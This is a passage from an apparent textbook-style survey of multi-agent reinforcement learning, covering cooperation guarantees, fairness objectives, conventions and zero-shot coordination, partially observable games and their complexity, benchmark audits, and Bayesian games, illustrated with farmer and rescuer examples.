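The guarantee follows from the fact that the advantage of a joint action is the sum of these individual advantages. If J is the team's expected discounted reward, then

J(new policies) ≥ J(old policies) + Σₘ (Lₘ − C·Dₘ),

where Lₘ is the expected advantage of the m-th agent's change, Dₘ is how far its policy moved in the state where it moved most, and C is a constant. An agent can always leave its policy alone, which makes its term zero, so an agent that chooses the best available change never makes its term negative. The team's reward therefore never falls from one round of updates to the next. It also converges, and any set of policies that the process settles on is a Nash equilibrium.

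This guarantee holds for any number of agents, even if they have different actions and policies. But it doesn't ensure that the team reaches the best outcome, as the role problem shows. If two farmers both choose between two gates at random, each gate is equally good for either farmer as long as the other keeps choosing at random. Every advantage is zero, so neither farmer changes policy, and the team's reward stays at 0.5 when it could be 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, and the reward has never fallen. In practice, random variation in the farmers' experience would probably push them towards one arrangement or the other, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

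The guarantee also assumes exact advantages and a state that every agent can see. For a single agent, the penalty coefficient C is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage. That multiplier is 360 at γ = 0.9 and 39,600 at γ = 0.99, so the policies could hardly change under the penalty. The practical algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO, replace the penalty with a simpler limit on each policy change, so they only approximate the procedure in the theorem.

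### When a shared objective treats agents unequally

If agents have different rewards, the same method can maximise their total. The total takes no account of how the rewards are distributed, so the best plan may leave one agent doing all the work. Xu and colleagues replace the total with a sum of transformed rewards,

Σᵢ Uα(Vᵢ), where Uα(x) = x^(1−α)/(1 − α), or ln x if α = 1.

Vᵢ is agent i's expected long-run reward plus a small constant that keeps Vᵢ positive. At α = 0, the formula gives the sum of all the Vᵢ. As α grows, the formula gives more weight to the worst-off agents, and in the limit only the worst-off agent counts.

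Suppose one plan gives two farmers 50 and 10, and another gives them 25 each. The unequal plan has the higher total, 60 against 50. At α = 0.5 it still scores slightly higher, with 20.5 against 20. At α = 1 the equal plan scores higher, because 25 × 25 is more than 50 × 10. At α = 1, an extra unit for the poorer farmer under the unequal plan counts five times as much as one for the richer farmer.

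Xu and colleagues prove that sequential updates never lower this fair objective and again settle only on Nash equilibria. They test the method on two social dilemmas. In Common Harvest, apples regrow only if the agents leave enough unpicked. In CleanUp, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river, which benefits everyone.

In Common Harvest, the fair algorithms collected slightly more apples than the versions that maximise the total, and divided them more equally. In CleanUp, they collected barely more apples, and FMAPPO, an earlier fairness method without a convergence guarantee, seemed to do better than either new algorithm. Higher values of α generally led to more equal outcomes in both games, but values above 1 made training unstable because the objective then depended heavily on the agents that were learning worst.

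The agents in these tests had different rewards, but all were trained to maximise the same fair objective, which turns a mixed-motive game into a common-payoff one. The equilibria are stable because no agent can improve the shared objective by changing only its own behaviour. A selfish agent might still gain by leaving work on the river to others. The method suits a designer who controls all the agents and wants to divide the benefits fairly, but it gives agents with rival owners no reason to adopt the objective.

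### Conventions

The labels that solved the role problem create another problem when agents from separately trained teams work together. Suppose two teams train separately. In the first, farmer 1 learns to take the upper gate and farmer 2 the lower, while in the second they learn the opposite. Each team fills both roles every time and scores 1. If farmer 1 from the first team then works with farmer 2 from the second, both go to the upper gate and they score 0.

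Each arrangement is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if everyone uses the same one. Self-play means testing agents with the partners they trained with, and cross-play means testing them with partners from another training run. Here the agents score perfectly in self-play and get the worst possible score in cross-play, although nothing went wrong in either training run. Garrido-Merchán warns of this gap between a central planner's solution and the choices of separate agents.

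The number of possible conventions grows quickly with the size of the team. Two farmers can divide two roles in 2 ways, four can divide four roles in 24 ways, and ten can divide ten roles in about 3.6 million ways. If four farmers come from four separate training runs and every convention is equally likely, they fill all four roles with probability 0.09, the same as four identical farmers choosing at random.

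Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents to cooperate with independently trained partners the first time they meet. In the usual version, the partners come from separate runs of the same training method, so its designers can look for a convention that every run will find. Suppose two farmers get a reward of 3 each for meeting at either of two identical gates, or 2 each for meeting at a third gate that looks different. Self-play leads to one of the identical gates and a reward of 3. But separate runs pick the same gate only half the time, so agents from different runs average 1.5 when paired in cross-play. Farmers who always go to the third gate get 2 with any partner who reasons the same way. Randomly swapping the names of the two identical gates during training can teach agents to choose the third gate, because preferring one of the identical gates then brings no benefit.

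Ad hoc teamwork drops the assumption that partners use the same method. An agent must join teammates whose policies may have come from any source. People are the obvious example, because they did not train with the agent, differ from one another, and often make mistakes.

### Training with varied partners

An agent trained with many kinds of partner is less likely to rely on one convention. The usual method is to train a population of partners first, then train a new agent to work with all of them. Fictitious co-play, for example, builds the population by running self-play many times from different random starting points. It also saves copies of the agents partway through training, so the partners vary in skill. Other methods reward the population for behaving in varied ways.

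Much of this work uses Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen. They fetch ingredients, cook soup and deliver it, and they can easily block each other's way. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fixed list of partners can't cover the variety of human strategies in a complex kitchen. The method in that paper, GAMMA, learns to generate new partners instead:

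1. Collect recordings of pairs playing the game, from people or from simulated agents.
2. Train one neural network to compress a recording into a few numbers, z, that summarise the player's style and skill. Train another to predict the player's actions from z and the game so far.
3. At the start of each training episode, draw a new z at random. The prediction network then plays as a partner of that kind.
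4. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a "Cooperator" that does well on average over these partners.

The variable z is hidden, or latent, because the Cooperator never sees it. With a few recordings of human play, a designer can also draw z from the region where human players tend to fall. Liang and colleagues assume 20 to 50 recordings, which would be too few to train a reliable imitation of human play from scratch.

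Eighty people recruited online each played 60-second rounds with one agent at a time. In the kitchen with the most possible strategies, an agent trained with the best population of simulated partners scored 64 with people. Using GAMMA to generate partners from the same population raised the score to 88. The version of GAMMA that focused on human-like partners did best in both kitchens in the study, beating the strongest earlier methods by 60% in one and 43% in the other.

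A generator cannot produce partners with strategies that its training recordings lack. In the harder kitchen, players could make onion or tomato soup, but one of the populations had never learned to use tomatoes. The partners generated from that population did not use tomatoes either, and the resulting agent coordinated poorly with people. When Liang and colleagues trained the generator only on human recordings, the method improved on simple imitation in just one of the two kitchens.

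Every game in this study had two players. Liang and colleagues say that with their current techniques, the amount of data needed would grow exponentially with the number of agents. This is a more serious data problem than training separate networks, because the training set must cover combinations of partners as well as individual partners.

### From two partners to four

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods in games with two and four agents. In the four-agent game, the agents start together on a five-by-five grid and must spread out to four different destinations. They all see the whole state and share a reward. The two-agent games are Overcooked kitchens, and the table includes one of them, Counter Circuit. Scores in the two games are on different scales.

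| Training method | Four agents, self-play | Four agents, cross-play | Two agents, self-play | Two agents, cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play only | 990 | 77 | 158 | 32 |
| Fictitious co-play | 987 | 236 | 103 | 107 |
| GAMMA | 943 | 146 | 66 | 74 |
| State blocking | 982 | 957 | 246 | 168 |

Kang and colleagues propose state blocking, which trains partners that lose reward for being near certain states, such as a particular square of the grid. These partners have to find another way to do the task, so changing the blocked state produces partners with different habits. The main agent then trains with a mixture of these partners and copies of itself, under the normal rewards. A scheduler gradually stops blocking states that the task requires, such as the place where players pick up plates.

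The two pairs of columns show why success with one partner may be misleading. In the two-agent kitchen, agents trained by fictitious co-play did about as well with strangers as with copies of themselves. In the four-agent game, the scores of agents trained the same way fell by three quarters when they played with strangers. Kang and colleagues attribute this failure to the number of possible conventions, which grows factorially with the number of agents. But the two games also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding two agents. Running the same task with two, three and four agents would be a better test.

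A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores doesn't by itself show that an agent plays well with strangers, because an agent that plays equally badly with everyone has no gap. In the kitchen, the gap was 8 for GAMMA and 78 for state blocking, but the agents trained with state blocking scored more than twice as much with strangers.

Varied partners accounted for much of the improvement. The kitchen cross-play score fell from 168 to 38 when Kang and colleagues removed the partners with blocked states, and to 69 when they removed the copies of the main agent. They report that state blocking also did best with partners trained by other methods, which is closer to ad hoc teamwork. In a study with 40 people, the state-blocking agents had the highest scores in all five kitchens.

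Liang and colleagues found that their own method worked best, as did Kang and colleagues, but the comparisons are not perfectly even. Kang and colleagues tuned their method separately for each environment but used the official implementations of earlier methods. GAMMA also looks better in its own tests with people than in cross-play with artificial partners, so an agent's ranking may depend on which unfamiliar partners it is tested with.

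The results weaken the objection that training for diversity always takes more data. State blocking used 30 million training steps, the same as plain self-play, while GAMMA used 100 million and a method that varies the kitchen layouts used 3 billion. But the results also give some support to the objection that diversity does not help in many tasks. Most methods did well in cross-play in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, and agents trained only by self-play kept about three quarters of their score with unfamiliar partners in the Cramped Room kitchen. Training with varied partners helps most when a task has several good but incompatible solutions.

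### Working out who the partner is

In these coordination games the partners share a reward, so they only need to find compatible ways of working. In a social dilemma, an agent also has to work out whether its partner will reward cooperation or exploit it. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that training with varied partners can lead selfish learners to cooperate in social dilemmas too.

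In each game, two agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 1 point, mutual defection gave 0, and a lone defector got 2 while the cooperator lost 1. A learning agent spent half its games with another learning agent and half with a fixed policy drawn at random. Like tit-for-tat, the fixed policies responded only to the previous round, but their responses were random probabilities of cooperating. The learning agents were not told which kind of partner they had, but they remembered the whole game so far, so they could work it out from the partner's moves and adapt before the game ended.

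Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. One was a standard method called A2C. The other, predictive policy improvement, learned to predict how games unfold and then simulated 15 rounds ahead to choose its moves. Over ten training runs, the learners in this mixed pool settled on cooperation with one another under both algorithms. The experimenters then changed the training in two ways:

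| Training | Result between two learners |
| --- | --- |
| Half the games with random fixed policies, partner's identity hidden | Cooperation |
| The same mixture, but each learner is told what kind of partner it has | Defection |
| Games only with another learner | Defection |

Telling the agents more about their partners made them defect. Weis and colleagues' explanation depends on extortion, which means playing so that the partner's best reply is to cooperate while the extorter takes a larger share.

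For example, with the same payoffs, an extorter might cooperate 80% of the time after its partner has cooperated, and never after its partner has defected. A partner that always defects soon gets nothing, while one that always cooperates averages 0.6 per round to the extorter's 1.2. A partner that adapts to maximize its own payoff will therefore cooperate, even though the extorter earns twice as much.

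Learners become adaptable because the random fixed policies require different replies. An adaptable learner can be extorted, so other learners discover that extorting it works better than always defecting. But each learner is now both extorter and target. If two players rigidly followed the 80% rule, a chance defection would eventually lead them into permanent mutual defection. Each would do better by cooperating more, and as both adjust, they end up cooperating fully. This process never starts if learners already know their partners' identities, because they don't need to adapt during the game.

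Weis and colleagues checked these steps separately. An agent trained only with random fixed policies learned to identify its partner and find a good reply within a single game. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of the first learned to extort that copy. Two extorters trained together moved towards cooperation. The last step was less reliable with A2C, where some runs later fell back into mutual defection.

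The comparison with games against learners only is also harder to interpret for predictive policy improvement than for A2C. Predictive policy improvement starts with practice data from games between random fixed policies. When the experimenters removed the fixed policies from training, they also replaced these data with random moves, which might account for part of the difference. A2C had no such practice data and still ended in defection when it played against learners only.

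The study is good evidence that the variety of partners in training can determine whether two selfish learners cooperate. However, each game has only two agents, and both see every move. Extortion works here because an agent can withdraw cooperation from one partner, but this threat would have little effect in the farmers' public-goods game with a hundred members. We don't yet know whether varied partners would produce cooperation in such a group.

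## When agents see different parts of the world

In Weis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments, both agents saw every move. On an irrigation channel, the upstream farmer may see silt that the downstream farmer cannot, while only the downstream farmer knows how much water arrives. Each has information that the other needs to act well.

### Markov games with private observations

A partially observable stochastic game, which Cunha, Castellini and colleagues (2023), in *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs*, define for any number of agents, adds two objects to a Markov game:

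- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, such as "low flow" and "normal flow".
- O(**o** | s′, **a**) is the observation function. It gives the probability that the agents receive the joint observation **o** when the joint action **a** has led to state s′. Each agent sees only its own part of **o**.

An agent's policy now maps its private history (its own past actions and observations) to its next action. The world still has the Markov property, but the agents may not be able to see its state.

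If all the agents share one reward, the model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Two farms under one landlord form a Dec-POMDP when each farmer sees only one stretch of the channel. No agent has a selfish reason to defect, so a Dec-POMDP isolates the effect of hidden information on cooperation.

### Why a belief is enough for one agent but not for two

A single agent can replace its whole history with a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. After taking action a and observing o, it updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

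b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

Suppose a lone farmer initially thinks the channel is equally likely to be silted or clear. The flow is low 80% of the time if the channel is silted and 20% of the time if it is clear. After one low reading, the farmer should be 80% sure of silt, and after two low readings, 94% sure. One low and one normal reading, in either order, bring the belief back to 50%. The farmer can forget the readings and keep only the current belief, because the same action is best after any history that leads to that belief. The problem is then a Markov decision process with the belief as its state.

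This stops working with a second agent, because the best action can differ even when the belief is the same. Suppose two farmers must clear a blockage together, and a farmer who turns up alone wastes a day. Two low gauge readings could make a farmer 94% sure that there is silt in the channel, whether the gauge is private or visible to both farmers. With a shared gauge, the neighbour has seen the readings too and will probably turn up, but with a private one, the neighbour may have no idea that anything is wrong.

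Each farmer has to estimate both the state of the channel and what the other farmer has seen. Because the other farmer is doing the same, each also has to form beliefs about the other's beliefs. Garrido-Merchán notes that, in general, no finite summary of an agent's history contains everything the agent needs.

### The two rescuers

Garrido-Merchán uses a one-step problem to illustrate how separate information hurts a team. A victim is behind the left or right door with equal probability. Two rescuers each receive a private signal that points to the correct door 80% of the time, and each must enter a door without talking to the other. They score 10 if both choose the correct door and −10 if both choose the wrong one. If they split up, they lose c points.

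When the signals agree, a planner who saw both would send both rescuers to the door they favour. Both signals are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04, which contributes 6.4 − 0.4 = 6.0 to the expected score. When the signals disagree, the planner has to guess but can still keep the rescuers together, for an average score of 0. The planner's expected score is therefore 6.0, however large the penalty for splitting up.

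Separate rescuers need a rule for each of their two possible signals. Each has four such rules: always go left, always go right, follow the signal, or do the opposite. These are the expected scores for all 16 pairs of rules:

| Rules | Expected score | If c = 20 | If c = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both follow their signals | 6 − 0.32c | −0.4 | 5.36 |
| Both always choose the same door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
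| One follows, the other has a fixed door | 3 − 0.5c | −7 | 2 |
| One follows, the other does the opposite | −0.68c | −13.6 | −1.36 |
| They have different fixed doors | −c | −20 | −2 |
| One does the opposite, the other has a fixed door | −3 − 0.5c | −13 | −4 |
| Both do the opposite | −6 − 0.32c | −12.4 | −6.64 |

If the penalty for splitting up is 20 points, the rescuers do best by ignoring their signals and always entering the same door, for an expected score of 0. If the penalty is 2 points, they do best by following their signals, for an expected score of 5.36. Sharing their signals would raise the expected score by 6 points in the first case and only 0.64 in the second.

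When c = 20, both rescuers following their signals is also a Nash equilibrium, even though their expected score is −0.4. If only one of them switched to a fixed door, the expected score would fall to −7. Two learners could therefore get stuck at this equilibrium even though they share a reward and have only one decision to make.

Whether private information is worth using depends on its quality as well as on the cost of miscoordination. Garrido-Merchán concludes that only the cost matters, which is too strong as a general rule. With c = 20, following the signals becomes worthwhile once they are about 81% reliable, and at 90% it gives an expected score of 4.4. Slightly better signals would therefore have been worth using.

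### Why planning is hard even for two agents

The rescuers act only once, so their 16 pairs of rules fit in a small table. With two actions and two possible observations after each step, an agent has 128 possible non-random policies for a three-step problem, 32,768 for four steps and about 2.1 billion for five. A pair of such agents has 16,384 joint policies for three steps, about 1.1 billion for four and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ for five.

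In 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that it is NEXP-complete to decide whether agents in a Dec-POMDP with fewer steps than states can reach a given expected reward. This holds for any fixed number of agents greater than one. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, and any algorithm probably needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

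| Who acts | What they see | Difficulty of planning for a limited number of steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | The state | Polynomial time |
| Several agents with a shared reward | The state | Polynomial in the numbers of states and joint actions |
| One agent | Its own observations | PSPACE-complete, so probably not polynomial |
| Two or more agents with a shared reward | Their own separate observations | NEXP-complete, so certainly not polynomial |

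The proof uses a puzzle about covering an n-by-n floor with tiles, given rules about which types may lie next to each other. In the corresponding Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, one binary digit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, incompatible tiles for adjacent squares, or the wrong tile for the top-left corner.

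Neither agent knows which square the other has seen, so each needs a tile ready for every square, and all the tiles must fit together. The agents can be sure of not losing points only if a valid tiling exists. For a floor 2²⁰ squares wide, the environment can reveal both squares in 80 steps, but a complete tiling covers about 1.1 trillion squares. If the agents could tell each other their squares, they would need only two tiles that obeyed the rules for those squares.

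The problem remains hard even when the agents' combined observations reveal the entire state. Bernstein and colleagues showed this by adding a third agent that sees the entire state but cannot affect anything. The problem is still NEXP-complete because the two agents that act have no access to what the third one sees.

Hidden state therefore makes planning hard even without many agents or mixed motives. Planning for two agents with a shared reward is easy when both can see the state, but NEXP-complete when they see different parts of it. The theorem concerns the worst case, but many particular problems, including the rescuers', are much easier.

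### A coordinator who issues rules

One way to plan for agents with separate information is to imagine a coordinator who knows only the information they all share. Garrido-Merchán credits this common-information method to Nayyar and colleagues (2013). The coordinator can give a rescuer a rule, such as "enter the door that your signal points to", but it cannot choose the door itself because the best choice depends on a signal it has not seen.

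1. The coordinator keeps a belief about the state and about every agent's private information.
2. It gives each agent a rule that maps that agent's private information to an action.
3. The agents apply their rules, and some of what happens may become common knowledge.
4. The coordinator uses this new common knowledge to update its belief, then issues new rules.

For the rescuers, the coordinator's belief has eight entries, one for each combination of the victim's door and the two signals. For example, the probability that the victim is on the left and both signals indicate left is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, while the probability that both signals indicate right with the victim still on the left is 0.02. This belief is sufficient for planning because it covers both the world and what each rescuer has seen, whereas a belief about the victim alone is not sufficient.

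There is now only one decision-maker, so methods for one-agent problems with hidden state apply. Its best plan is exactly as good as the best set of separate policies. The difficulty is now the number of rules to choose from, since an agent with k possible pieces of private information and m actions has mᵏ possible rules.

| Agents | Possible private observations | Actions | Rules for each agent | Combinations of rules |
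| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 65,536 | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

The coordinator must choose among these combinations at every step. If two farmers publish their gauge readings after each season, only each farmer's latest reading is private. With two possible readings and two actions, the coordinator has four rules to consider for each farmer each season. If the farmers never publish their readings, each has 32 possible sequences of readings by the fifth season, and the coordinator has about 4.3 billion rules to consider for each farmer. The method is therefore most useful when agents share most of what they observe, even if they share it late.

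Cunha and colleagues use a similar planner, which they describe as a trusted third party, to look for structure that could reduce the calculation. With a shared reward, the best achievable value is a convex function of the planner's belief, so the value of a mixture of two beliefs can't exceed the same mixture of their values. An algorithm can use this limit to rule out some plans without examining them in full. The planner still has to know the transition and observation functions, so the method doesn't cover how agents learn in an unfamiliar world.

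### Two special cases from 2026

Two papers from 2026 show how additional assumptions can make learning practical. Both study potential games, in which there is a single function that changes by the same amount as an agent's expected reward whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Any game with a shared reward is a potential game, because the expected reward can serve as this function.

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, assume that the agents' dynamics are decoupled. Each agent has its own part of the state, which only that agent's actions can change, and its observations depend only on that part. For example, farmers might each water their own field but share the income from the harvest. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that this kind of independence reduces the complexity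 of planning from NEXP-complete to NP-complete if the agents' observations together also reveal the state.

Jordan and Kamgarpour require old information to lose its importance, but the observations need not reveal the state. Suppose a farmer could hold either of two beliefs about a field, depending on past actions and observations. Each new action and observation must bring the two beliefs closer by at least a fixed proportion. If that proportion is 20%, ten observations reduce the difference to at most 11% of the original, and twenty reduce it to about 1%. The agents can then ignore all but the last few steps with little loss.

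Under these assumptions and a condition on which recent histories the agents encounter, the agents learn an approximate Nash equilibrium without communicating. The time and experience they need grow faster than a polynomial but more slowly than an exponential, and do not grow exponentially with the number of agents. In simulations of a shared transmission channel and a cooperative navigation task, the approximation improved as the agents remembered more steps.

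The farmers' irrigation channel does not meet the assumptions, because if one farmer shirks, it can silt up for both. The public-goods game is a potential game, so even where the assumptions hold, agents may learn an equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

In *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, Yang and Doan (2026) allow agents to affect one another's surroundings but assume that the agents share some of their information. Each agent compresses the shared history and its own memory into a fixed number of internal states, such as the last few observations. It then chooses actions using these states and its latest observation.

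The agents improve their policies together using a gradient method. After T rounds, the most any agent could gain on average by changing only its own policy is bounded by a term of order 1/√T plus an error caused by the compression. More training reduces only the first term. The second depends on how far the belief based on the compressed history can be from the belief based on the full shared history, and it disappears if the compression loses nothing relevant. The theorem assumes that agents know the exact advantage of each action, which they would have to estimate in practice.

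Yang and Doan tested a neural-network version on three games with two agents and a shared reward. In one, the agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. Opening the treasure door adds 10 to the reward, opening the tiger's door subtracts 100, and listening subtracts 1 and gives only a noisy clue about where the tiger is. Agents with internal states did consistently better than agents that used only their current observation. This is evidence that a short memory can be useful, but the tests didn't cover large groups or agents whose interests partly conflict.

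### Do benchmarks test hidden state?

A game can hide much of its state without requiring agents to work out what is hidden. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Hu and colleagues used to test HetDPS, became one of the most popular tests of cooperation under partial observation. Each learning agent controls one unit with a limited field of view.

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could see only their own number and the time step. Such agents can do little more than play back a memorised sequence of moves. They won as often as agents with normal observations on several maps, and failed to learn a good policy at all on only four of the 14. The armies always had the same units and started in the same places, so the agents did not need to see what was happening.

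Ellis and colleagues also argue that hidden information tests cooperation only if one agent sees something relevant to another's choice that the other can neither see nor infer. Units in SMAC had such wide fields of view that they mostly saw the same things. SMACv2, the replacement benchmark, randomises the units and their starting positions in every battle. In a harder version, only the first unit to spot an enemy is certain to see it, so that unit's behaviour has to alert the others. Ellis and colleagues report that memorised sequences of actions no longer work and that leading algorithms struggle in many of the new battles.

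In Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, each player can see everyone's cards except their own. Players give one another a limited number of clues and often have to infer why a teammate chose a particular clue. Overcooked, by contrast, originally showed both cooks the whole kitchen. In 2025, Gessler and colleagues published OvercookedV2, which hides information from teammates.

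In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents in 37 scenarios with two standard algorithms to find out what these games demand in practice. They compared networks that could remember past observations with networks that used only the current one. They also measured whether one agent's private history helped predict another agent's action beyond what the other agent's own history showed.

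| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory improves the score | A teammate's private information predicts actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-Particle Environments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Original StarCraft maps | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| StarCraft maps in the style of SMACv2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| MaBrax, in which agents control parts of one robot | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 |

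Memory improved the score in only 16 of the 37 scenarios. The OvercookedV2 redesign seems to have worked as intended, because teammates' private information mattered in 9 of 11 kitchens, compared with 1 of 5 in the original game, but agents without memory still did as well as agents with it. The StarCraft redesign had a less obvious effect, since private information predicted actions in two thirds of both the old and new maps.

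Memory helped on all nine of the original StarCraft maps, which seems to conflict with the findings of Ellis and colleagues. However, the two studies used different implementations of the game, and memory can also help an agent keep track of time, which is all it needs to follow a memorised sequence. A benefit from memory therefore does not prove that agents are inferring hidden information.

A lack of benefit also doesn't prove that a game is too easy. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues' earlier study, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), also found that memory made almost no difference in two-player Hanabi. They concluded that this version could be solved without history, partly because the agents could see the entire discard pile. In the 2026 audit, they instead said that the two algorithms had failed to make good use of memory, so stronger algorithms might give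 a different result. An agent may even be right to ignore what it sees, as the rescuers are when the penalty for splitting up is 20.

In a simpler experiment from the 2025 study, agents could avoid the problem of hidden information. Four agents each chose an action and tried to predict the others' choices, with a shared reward for accurate predictions. Agents with memory and observations scored 9.97. Agents that observed nothing still scored about 9, because they had settled on fixed conventions during training. When the experimenters replaced two of the four with agents that followed unfamiliar cycles of actions, every version scored between 4 and 5.

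The experimenters then trained new agents alongside the cycling partners, which started each game at a random point in their cycles. No prearranged convention could work, so the agents had to observe their partners. Networks with memory learned to identify the cycles and predict the partners' next actions. Networks without memory did worse, and agents without observations failed. The networks could infer hidden information, but they learned to do so only when the task required it.

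Some tasks are designed so that agents must share information to succeed. In one task from the Multi-Particle Environments, only the speaker knows the target and only the listener can move, so the listener depends on the speaker's messages to learn where to go. *MASBench* (2026) similarly splits the evidence needed to answer a question between two language-model agents, so that neither can answer it alone.

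### When seeing less helps agents cooperate

Barfuss and colleagues list uncertainty about the environment among the things that make cooperation hard to stabilise. But in experiments by Weis and colleagues, learners cooperated when they did not know what kind of partner they had, and defected when they were told. Hiding the state of the world can also lead agents with mixed motives to cooperate.

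Suppose two farmers decide whether to work on their channel before they know the weather. Each season is equally likely to be calm or stormy, whatever happened before, and an untended channel floods in a storm.

| Season | Both work | One works, one shirks | Both shirk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm | 3 each | worker 0, shirker 4 | 1 each |
| Stormy | 3 each | worker 1, shirker 0 | −2 each |

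In a calm season, a farmer gains 1 by shirking, whatever the other farmer does. In a stormy season, a farmer gains 3 by working. With a perfect forecast, both work before storms and shirk before calm weather, and each harvests 2 on average. Without a forecast, working gains each farmer (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average, so two selfish learners would both learn to work every season, and each would harvest 3.

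Imperfect forecasts can be better or worse than perfect ones. Suppose each farmer has a private forecast that is right with probability q, and the two forecasts err independently. After a forecast of calm weather, working gains a farmer 3(1 − q) − q = 3 − 4q on average. When q is below 75%, both farmers still work every season and harvest 3. At 80%, the forecasts are reliable enough that each farmer shirks when calm is predicted, but they are still sometimes wrong, so the channel is sometimes left untended before a storm. The average harvest drops to 1.7.

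Farmers with perfect forecasts could also cooperate in calm weather if they remembered each other's behaviour. Under grim trigger, a farmer who shirks gains 1 once and then loses an average of 1 in every later season, so a discount factor of at least 0.5 is enough to deter shirking. Farmers without forecasts can cooperate without memory or patience, but only if storms are common. If 80% of seasons are calm, a farmer without a forecast loses 0.2 on average by working. Both farmers then always shirk and harvest 0.4, while farmers with perfect forecasts harvest 1.4.

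## When goals, memories and reasoning are hidden

The farmers without a weather forecast lacked a fact about the world. A farmer can also lack facts about a neighbour, such as what the neighbour wants, can do or remembers, and whether and how the neighbour learns. These can be harder to discover than a fact like silt in a gauge, which affects the gauge whether or not anyone reads it. A neighbour who secretly plans to sell the farm can keep working until the day of the sale, so other farmers may see no sign of the plan before then.

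### A partner with an unseen memory

Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for that defector's partner. Both see every move in their own game. One player forgives a single defection but never cooperates again after a second. This player also counts defections by earlier partners, so a new partner does not know whether the count starts at zero or one.

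With γ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 to the newcomer in either case. If the count is zero, the newcomer can defect once and cooperate afterwards, for a total of 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32. If the count is one, the same defection ends cooperation and leaves the newcomer with 5 + 9 = 14. If p is the probability that the count is one, defecting once is worth 32 − 18p on average. This is better than steady cooperation only if p is below 1/9.

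The problem is partially observed because the newcomer can't see the count that determines what happens next, even though it knows the partner's rule and the original game has only one state. Steady cooperation never reveals the count. As with hidden goals, a modeller can add the count to the state and let the newcomer plan using a belief about it. If the partner learns, the hidden state also includes its learning rule.

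### Types and Bayesian games

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*, gave a single treatment for uncertainty about payoffs, available strategies and other players' information. Each agent has a type, which contains its private characteristics. Chance draws all the types before play begins, and each agent learns only its own. A Bayesian game is the list

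(N, A₁, …, Aₙ, Θ₁, …, Θₙ, p, u₁, …, uₙ),

where Θᵢ is the set of types that agent i might have, p gives the probability of each combination of types, and uᵢ(**a**, θ) is agent i's payoff when the agents take joint action **a** and have types θ. A policy now specifies what an agent does for each type it might have. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, every type of every agent does as well as it can, given its beliefs about the others' types. These are the ordinary Nash equilibria of the larger game that begins with the chance draw.

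The probabilities can matter as much as the payoffs. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a firm decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent cannot tell whether the entrant is strong or weak. If 60% of potential entrants are strong, the incumbent does best to accommodate every entrant, so weak firms enter too and profit from the strong firms' reputation. If fewer than a third were strong and all potential entrants entered, the incumbent would do better to fight.

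For most of the paper, Harsanyi assumes that the players' beliefs are consistent, meaning that they all come from one shared probability distribution. Agents from rival developers may not share one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, warns that agents with different prior beliefs may disagree about whether a threat is credible, so that one ignores a threat the other then carries out.

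To see how an agent learns about a type, suppose a farmer thinks a new neighbour is equally likely to be a reciprocator or a defector. As long as the farmer works, a reciprocator works in 90% of seasons and a defector in 10%. If the neighbour works in the first season, Bayes' rule gives

P(reciprocator | worked) = (0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

After a second season of work, the probability is 98.8%. But some defectors may imitate reciprocators until they have something large to gain. If the farmer initially gives such imitators a probability of 10% and plain defectors 40%, the beliefs change as follows:

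| Seasons in which the neighbour has worked | Reciprocator | Plain defector | Imitator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 77.6% | 6.9% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 82.7% | 0.8% | 16.5% |
| Very many | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |

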